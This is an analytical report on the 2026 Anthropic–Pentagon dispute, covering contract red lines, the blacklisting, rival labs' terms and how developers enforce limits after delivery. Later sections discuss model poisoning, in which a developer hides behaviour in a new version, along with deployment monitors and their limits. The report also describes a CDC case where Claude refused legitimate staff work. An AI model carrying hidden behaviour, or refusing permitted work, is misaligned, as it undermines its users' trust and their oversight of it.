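Hegseth's main objection was that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Amodei is not elected, unlike the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that sets legal limits on them. A veto would also create a practical problem. "Mass surveillance" has no precise definition, so somebody must decide whether a given intelligence operation counts. If the supplier has a say, a commander can't be sure in advance that the tool will be available. Thayer (2026) calls this "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position.

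The Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude. It was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026) reports Michael's later account of defence leaders realising how much they depended on it. A restriction that would be an inconvenience from one of five suppliers can determine what the military is able to do when it comes from the only one.

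Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit use case by case, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also said he knew of no operation that the restrictions had obstructed. That answer is convincing for operations already under way because, as the government came to accept in court, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or switch off a model it has delivered. The Pentagon has a point about planning, though, because it can't build Claude into an autonomous weapon, even a lawful one, without breaching its contracts.

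Michael's second objection was about emergencies. In early December he asked Amodei about a hypothetical in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the two sides have given very different accounts of this conversation. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to a red line.

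Anthropic denies asking for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The district court read Michael's declaration as describing an offer to make exceptions, which would have loosened the restrictions. But if Michael's account is right, his objection is sound. A missile attack may leave only minutes to respond, and an exception that depends on reaching a company executive would be useless in such an emergency. The obvious remedy is to write exceptions such as missile defence into the contract beforehand. Michael doubted that such distinctions would work. According to The Next Web, he told Amodei by email that the military does not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones.

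The third complaint concerned the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The Pentagon heard afterwards that Anthropic had questions about how the military had used its AI in the operation, and began to doubt that the company supported its aims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026). Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software contractor, and that the existing terms clearly permitted it. A military customer might reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions through a third party, since the next ones could come during an operation.

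Amodei told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude. Michael did not name the executive or point to any attempt to stop the use. The district court noted that the government's record does not show whether the question was about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. The incident shows at most that someone at Anthropic was curious or uneasy.

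The government's lawyers also pointed to a failure in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some staff prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it and outside partners to fix the problem. The incident is fair evidence that safeguards built for the public can get in the way of government work, but it has little to do with the two restrictions in dispute, which existed only as written terms in the Pentagon's version.

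### The ultimatum of February 24

The emails became tense in January. After weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to "engaging with your revised POV", and Amodei restated his red lines. Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on February 15 that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic and was pressing four developers to accept "all lawful purposes". That night Amodei emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

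Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on February 24. The only detailed account of the meeting is Heck's, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or open to tampering. At the end, he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

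Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. Under that law, he would declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

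These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to lose. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a supplier can be both, and that depending on a company one distrusts is the worst position to be in. That is a reasonable argument for finding more suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon would force a company to deliver software that it suspected the company might sabotage. The district court counted the Defense Production Act threat among the signs that the government did not really fear sabotage, and concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

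Amodei refused in his February 26 statement, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Privately, he told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Michael responded publicly by calling him a liar with a God complex.

### The posts of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to strong-arm the Pentagon. Agencies that relied on its products, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase them out. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

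Hegseth followed a little over an hour later on X. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking to "seize veto power" over military operations, and directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also went further than he had threatened on February 24 by declaring that, effective immediately, no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would stop a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Hegseth called the decision final.

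Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted, according to a source cited in *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (Axios, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers. If so, the two sides still disagreed about the kind of surveillance that Amodei had said the law did not foresee.

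### The formal designations

Hegseth announced the decision before his officials had prepared the paperwork. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying it is dated March 2, three days after the posts. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

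Michael said the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. By his account, it rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company allegedly asked for an approval role. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about the military operation. None of this is evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to. Michael argued that a company willing to fight the Pentagon over terms might one day sabotage the software it supplied. Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract.

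Hegseth signed the designations under two statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 supply-chain law), is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. Lin held the Section 3252 designation unlawful in August, but the appeals court upheld the one under the 2018 supply-chain law in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

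Hours before the notice arrived, Michael sent Amodei another draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He had taken the word "unlawful" out of a clause on bulk data collection, which essentially restored Anthropic's wording from the night before. This looks like a real concession, since a limit on bulk collection covers more than a limit on unlawful bulk collection. He still wanted one change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The difference was small but not trivial, because "only as permitted under" can mean that the rules must authorize a use, while "in accordance with" may require only that they don't forbid it.

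The email is hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as a hostile party. According to The Next Web, his financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. That is a conflict of interest, but an official intent on helping xAI would be unlikely to have kept trying to close a deal with Anthropic after the president had banned the company.

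The deal did not happen. On the same day, The Information, a technology news site, published an internal memo in which Amodei called much of the Pentagon's and OpenAI's messaging "straight up lies". The government later cited the memo as a reason for distrust, though there is no evidence that officials knew of it when they made the designation.

### How agencies removed Claude

Civilian agencies began to act within hours of Trump's post. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it provides to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after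 the US nuclear arsenal, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

None of these agencies had been involved in the dispute, and many had no plausible use for Claude in autonomous weapons. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage finance companies, also ended all use of Claude.

The Pentagon took longer because it had more to replace. On March 5 (March 6 according to Anthropic), its chief information officer ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, by about September 1. The order also covered contractors' work for the department. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the directives and the Section 3252 designation, but she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

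The government meanwhile became interested in a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, which the company announced on April 7 it would make available for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos that month. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. The government's interest is hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its software, since few systems are more sensitive than those that defend a government's networks.

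The removal of Claude went ahead but missed its deadline. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and he had an interest in presenting the change as a success.

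The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products (cited in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The department had planned to finish removing them by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many of its systems.

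## What have developers agreed to since the refusal?

The companies whose models replaced Claude had all accepted some form of the "any lawful use" term. xAI signed an agreement for classified networks a few days before Anthropic's deadline in February 2026, and OpenAI reached one on the day of the deadline. Google followed in April, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The known terms differ in what they forbid and in who can change the model's safeguards.

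No complete contract is public. OpenAI has published several paragraphs of its contract. Most of what is known about Google's terms comes from a leak to The Information, and what is known about xAI's comes from a defence official. In July, Senator Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the May contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

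### OpenAI's agreement of February 27

On February 23, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal" on classified work (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). The two reached a deal four days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune (2026). He later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

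OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic had fought over the first two. The contract language OpenAI published restricts all three uses less fully than the list suggests.

It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused. Use must also be consistent with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". "Applicable law" repeats the permission, and "operational requirements" are whatever the military needs, so only the protocols could add a restriction. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point out that no such protocols exist yet and that the military could probably write its own.

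The next sentence bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to direct it. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A government lawyer could argue that this doesn't require human control, because a commander who decides when and where to launch an autonomous weapon has already exercised judgment.

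The contract treats other high-stakes decisions the same way. The model may not take over a decision that already needs a person's approval "under the same authorities". OpenAI says its third red line rules out practices such as "social credit", in which a government scores its citizens. The published clause would prohibit this only if an existing rule required a person to approve the scores.

The contract then cites Directive 3000.09, with its date of January 25, 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as describing current policy without adding an obligation. Their reading may be too dismissive, since courts usually try to give every sentence of a contract some effect, and this sentence contains the word "must". A binding duty to test would partly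 meet Amodei's objection that the models are unreliable, but it would still allow an autonomous weapon that passed the tests.

For intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (which forbids unreasonable searches), two intelligence statutes, a presidential order and its own directives, all of which it has to follow anyway. The one apparent prohibition is on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and it is qualified by the words "as consistent with these authorities". Almost any official surveillance programme has some constraints, so few would count as "unconstrained". The February text also did not mention data that the government buys, though Warren writes that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

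Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the published extract as "all lawful use" followed by mostly "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told Howard and Versweyveld that he agreed. Tech Policy Press asked why the Pentagon had accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had just rejected from Anthropic, but the restrictions were probably not the same. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, adds that the government's interpretation is often the only one that counts when the model is used.

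### The March 2 addition

After a public backlash over surveillance, Altman approached Emil Michael and the two sides agreed to adjust the contract. OpenAI published the new language on March 2, but the two sides had not formally signed it a day later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On May 1, OpenAI said that its deal was still the one it had announced in early March, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. This suggests that the new language was still in the contract.

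The new language bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is clearly better than the February text because it omits the word "unconstrained" and covers data from brokers, which the Pentagon had reportedly wanted Anthropic's permission to analyse with Claude.

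But "intentionally" and "deliberate" are open to interpretation. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone in contact with a suspected foreign agent, and the answer includes profiles of 200 Americans. The analyst set out to investigate a foreigner, so the Pentagon could call the profiles incidental. The contract language that OpenAI has published doesn't define "domestic surveillance". Tillipman warns that compliance could therefore depend on how officials describe a task, regardless of what the model produces. She suggests either a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results or procedures for handling them.

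Other words are also unclear. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single query about which phones were near a protest might not count. A location record without its owner's name may not be "identifiable" by itself, although a model with enough other data could work out whose it is.

The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". This phrase could introduce the prohibition without limiting it, or it could limit the prohibition to surveillance that is already illegal. The government can lawfully buy some data about Americans, so on the first reading the Pentagon accepted a restriction on lawful use only three days after Hegseth denounced Anthropic for insisting on its own restrictions. On the second reading, OpenAI gained very little. The first reading seems slightly more plausible, because the parties had little reason to mention commercial data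 unless they wanted the clause to restrict something the law allows.

OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. OpenAI published no contract wording for this assurance, which may be narrow, since military commands have their own intelligence staff. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it issued the March 2 statement. Paul Nakasone, now an OpenAI board member, once led both Cyber Command and the NSA. Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the assurance, but it shows how closely OpenAI's services could approach the NSA without breaching it.

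### Does the contract freeze today's law?

Most of OpenAI's limits depend on law and policy, so they would weaken if the government relaxed either. OpenAI says the contract prevents the limits from weakening because it refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if the rules change. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law "applicable at the time the contract is signed".

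Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published language does not have this effect. Parties that want a contract to apply the law as it stood at signing can add a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements. Such clauses would be unnecessary if an ordinary reference to the law already meant the law on that date. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which concerned savings banks whose contracts with regulators required them to obey "all applicable statutes". Congress later changed the accounting rules that the regulators had promised the banks. The Supreme Court did not read the contracts as freezing the old law, though the government could still owe damages for the change.

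Some of their other cases are less relevant. In one from 1911, a railroad had promised a couple free travel for life, but Congress then banned free passes and the couple lost their claim. The case shows that a contract cannot protect conduct that Congress later forbids. The worry about OpenAI's contract is the reverse, that the government will later permit something it now forbids. A Pentagon promise not to use one company's product in a certain way would not limit what laws Congress could pass. The Pentagon could therefore probably have agreed to a freeze, and the weakness of OpenAI's claim is that the published contract contains no words that create one.

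OpenAI's best evidence is the date attached to Directive 3000.09, but that date appears only in the sentence about testing. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" with no date. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, noted that the Pentagon can change its own policies "whenever it wants". Hegseth would not need Congress to do this, as he would to change a statute.

Tillipman is more cautious about the supposed freeze, because nobody can assess it without seeing the full agreement. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the relevant clause. When The Intercept (2026) asked in March for specific contract language, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's earlier public statements.

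A freeze would also do little if OpenAI could not act on a breach. The company says it could terminate the contract, but by then the use it objected to would already have happened. If the deal is an other transaction agreement, like the 2025 prototype contracts, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated, and it has not published any.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI also says it controls the technical safeguards around its models. When it announced the deal, it wrote it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. The document that called for "minimal refusal rates" seemed to contradict this, though OpenAI says it rejected that wording.

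Several details in The Intercept's account count against OpenAI. The records request covered only final, signed contracts and expressly excluded drafts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. The clause is in contract version P00003, and OpenAI appears to have agreed to an expanded version with that number in a separate document that it and the government signed on February 6. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the government lawyer who had confirmed the document as the signed version withdrew that confirmation, saying the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

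None of this proves that OpenAI accepted the clause. An office can release the wrong file, and two versions of an amendment can have the same number while the parties are still negotiating. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, suggested such a mix-up when he spoke of possible "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

The dispute was still unresolved in mid-September 2026. The Pentagon could settle it by releasing the redacted text under the same heading in the February 27 version.

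Even if the phrase had stayed in, OpenAI's red lines would still have applied, since a model can refuse very little and still refuse the uses they prohibit. But the phrase would have given the Pentagon grounds to complain whenever OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful request. Tillipman asks which term would then prevail, the permission for all lawful purposes or OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack. The answer is not in the published extracts. It might be in the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 document, but The Intercept found that the government had blacked out that entire section.

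Altman told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That sounds as if OpenAI is relying more on the Pentagon's patience than on a contractual right. Still, Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control of the deployment may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted would have.

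### What xAI and Google accepted

xAI agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems, Axios reported on February 23. A defence official confirmed the signing, and xAI did not respond to requests for comment. The contract might contain limits like OpenAI's or none at all. Altman predicted to his staff that at least one company, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but that was a competitor's guess.

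The xAI and Google documents that The Intercept obtained have no "System Oversight" section. This is weak evidence about the companies' classified work, because the government had not yet released the agreements that cover it.

Google signed its deal with the Pentagon on April 27, despite a protest letter from hundreds of employees. It confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended its Pentagon contract to provide API access, which lets the customer's software send requests to Gemini (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The other known terms come from press reports. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Information, reports that the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" and that Google must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters at the government's request. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in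 classified projects* quotes a clause that denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

Google's spokesperson said the company still backed a consensus against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". This states Google's position but does not commit the Pentagon to anything. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" may also allow both uses if a person supervises them. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

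If these reports are accurate, Google gave up more than OpenAI. OpenAI says the Pentagon has to persuade it to change safeguards that block a request. Under the reported terms, Google has to help change its safeguards. Many such changes would be harmless, because filters designed for the public can block ordinary military questions. But none of the reported terms lets Google decline a change that would enable a lawful use it opposes.

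Procurement law did not require either company to accept these terms. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that contractors can restrict how the government uses their products, to an extent that depends on the contract type and what the parties negotiate.

### The agreements of May 2026

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. It covers networks for secret information and for the most highly classified work. According to a spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies already had contracts on May 1 and others were still finalising details. Oracle joined the list hours after the first announcement.

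The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use". Neither phrase is necessarily contract language.

The eight companies also supply different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing infrastructure, so their contracts may have little to do with how a model behaves. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, whose safeguards the Pentagon could alter once it had the weights. Warren pointed out in July that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model.

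Two anonymous accounts suggest that at least some contracts contain limits. *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) reports a source's claim that the Pentagon had agreed to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' civil and constitutional rights. Another source told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, that one company's contract calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The promises about policy and rights mostly repeat duties the Pentagon already has. The oversight language could go further, depending on its exact wording.

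In February, OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight contracts were identical, and whether any company had received narrower terms than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

The table leaves out the oversight language that the Associated Press described, because its source did not name the company.

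| Developer | Use permitted | Limits written in | Who controls safeguards | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human; intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data | OpenAI, by its own account | Published extracts and company description (OpenAI); redacted contract (The Intercept) |
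| xAI (SpaceX) | All lawful use | Unknown | Unknown | Defence official and press reporting (Axios) |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | No binding limits reported | Google, with a duty to help adjust them at the government's request | Reported terms (The Jerusalem Post, Washington Examiner); company statement |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | Pentagon announcement (War Department) |
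| Oracle | Lawful use | Unknown | Unknown | Company description (Oracle) |
| Nvidia, Reflection | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Probably the Pentagon, if it holds the weights | Pentagon announcement (War Department); control of safeguards inferred from open models |

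## Can a developer enforce a limit after delivery?

OpenAI says it can enforce a limit after delivery, while Anthropic told two courts that it cannot. Both may be right, because they deliver their models differently. To block a forbidden request, a developer usually needs its own software or staff wherever the request is processed. On a classified network, it can have them only if the government lets them in. Refusals trained into the model are the exception, because they are delivered with it.

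### Five means of enforcement

Developers build some limits into the weights. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. It also trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. These refusals don't depend on monitoring, so they work on a classified network as well as on a public website, though the developer doesn't find out about those on the classified network. But the model has only the information the user gives it, so a request to match two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the phones belong to a foreign spy ring or to people at a protest in Ohio.

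Classifiers work outside the model. On a public service, the developer runs them itself, so it can review flagged conversations, suspend an account or adjust a classifier without retraining the model. It can also compare many requests from one customer, which may show that a series of innocent-looking searches adds up to surveillance. On a classified network, the classifiers have to run inside the network, and only people with security clearances may read what they flag. The developer can still do these things there only if the government lets it operate the classifiers.

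A usage policy cannot by itself block a prohibited use. It may allow the developer to end the contract over a breach, but the developer has to learn of the breach first. Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses Claude, which may be why one of its executives reportedly asked a contractor about the Maduro operation. A written limit can still restrain a customer that intends to comply. The Pentagon presumably expected to follow Anthropic's policy, since otherwise it would have had little reason to fight over the wording.

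Some developers also send employees with security clearances to work alongside the customer. These employees might notice something that a classifier would miss, such as a plan to connect the model to a weapon, but they see only what the customer shows them. Anthropic told the appeals court that its engineers could reach a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its oversight. An engineer who saw a breach could object, but could not describe classified details to colleagues without clearances. The company's leaders might then have to decide, without knowing exactly what had happened, whether to end a contract.

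Finally, a developer can withhold the next version. The customer keeps the model it has, but that model loses value as rivals improve theirs. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) calls this "withdrawal leverage" and argues that the mere possibility of withdrawal gives a supplier bargaining power once the military has built its work around one model. Anthropic gave up much of this leverage during the dispute by promising to keep providing models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch and the government allowed it.

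Withdrawal is much more powerful when the developer controls access to the running model. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the company turned both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It could not have turned off a copy of Claude on a classified network.

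### Claude Gov: a fixed model

Anthropic's part in a classified deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, using the model does not change its weights, and Anthropic can't patch the model the way it could patch ordinary software. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before letting it replace the old one.

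*Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* recounts a sworn statement in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, compared a delivered model to a cake served in a restaurant. Neither the diner nor the chef can change the recipe once the cake is on the table, and if it lacks even a teaspoon of baking soda, the chef has to bake another.

Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't read the scores and that the monitor can't block a request or affect the model's answer. Any checking is therefore up to the customer.

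The evidence largely rules out the "kill switch" that Michael implied when he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic stated under oath that it has no back door or remote switch, and the government did not rebut this. In a later declaration, Michael described ways Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery, including through cleared engineers, but they would need the Pentagon's permission to touch the model.

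His warning about "drift" was also mistaken, at least for a fixed model, which doesn't degrade as new data comes in. It may do worse on unfamiliar work, but so may any other developer's model.

The same facts show how little Anthropic could do to enforce its red lines. Before delivery, it could have tried to train Claude Gov to refuse mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, but the district court described the limits on military use as purely contractual, so Anthropic was relying on the Pentagon to comply with them.

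### OpenAI's cloud-only design

When OpenAI announced its own agreement, it criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. That description fits Claude Gov. OpenAI says its models stay in the cloud, behind a safety stack it runs, with classifiers it can update. Cleared engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

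If the design works as described, OpenAI can notice and block a forbidden request, which Anthropic can't do with Claude Gov. But the evidence for this is OpenAI's own account. For secret work, the "cloud" sits inside a classified network, so OpenAI's ordinary staff can't watch the traffic, and people with clearances have to review what the classifiers flag. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many such people it has, how much they see, or whether they may stop a request during an operation. It also did not say whether the Pentagon must approve classifier updates first.

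Classifiers are poorly suited to enforcing OpenAI's red lines on surveillance and weapons, because a breach often depends on facts that are not in the request. A classifier may be unable to tell whether a phone's owner is American, or whether an officer will review a target before anyone attacks it. OpenAI's safety layer might still catch plenty of obvious misuse, so Amodei was too dismissive when he called it "safety theater" in his leaked memo. He was writing about a rival that had just won the business his company had lost.

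### Does cloud-only delivery rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI says that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons because they would require "edge deployment". That means running the model on the device itself, such as a drone's onboard computer. A simple chain shows why this doesn't follow:

1. A drone sends video to a data centre.
2. The model there identifies a truck as a missile launcher and concludes that it meets the criteria for an attack.
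3. Other software sends the truck's position to the drone with an order to strike.
4. The drone's onboard software, which can be fairly simple, steers to the truck and releases a weapon.

No person chose the target or approved the attack, so this is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, even though the model never left the data centre. In the appeals court's opinion, Katsas listed similar steps when he described how Claude could be used in war: identifying a target, determining that it meets the criteria and launching a strike. None of these steps requires the model to be on board the weapon.

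Cloud-only delivery does impose some limits. Suppose the video link and the model together take five seconds. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 70 metres in that time, which tracking software on the drone could correct for. But five seconds could be far too long for stopping an incoming missile, and an enemy that jammed the radio link would cut the drone off from the model. Cloud-only delivery therefore rules out weapons that need the model to react almost instantly or to work without a connection, but it still allows a drone to hunt trucks where the connection is good.

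OpenAI's other safeguards might stop this use, but its classifiers would check only the second step. The question about the truck and the model's answer can be identical whether an officer reviews the answer or software sends it straight to the drone. The third step determines which happens, and the Pentagon or a contractor may have written the software for it. OpenAI's engineers might know about it if they helped build the system. Otherwise, the company depends on its contract, which requires human control only where existing rules require it.

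### Could a developer hide a limit in the next version?

The government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuits. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained how it delivers the model, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would train hidden behaviour into a new version.

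The change hurt the government's credibility, but the new argument deserves an answer. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covers the July 30 hearing, where government lawyer James Harlow argued that the army can take a rifle apart and check it against the specifications but can't do that with a frontier model. He added that each new version is another chance to slip in a guardrail. Judge Lin asked whether a drone maker couldn't also hide something in its next shipment. Harlow replied that models are far larger and more opaque than hardware or traditional software.

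The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a simple change. Evaluators give a new Claude model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. If Anthropic had trained the new version to refuse targeting questions, evaluators would see the refusals as soon as they asked such questions. The Pentagon could then reject the new version and keep the old one.

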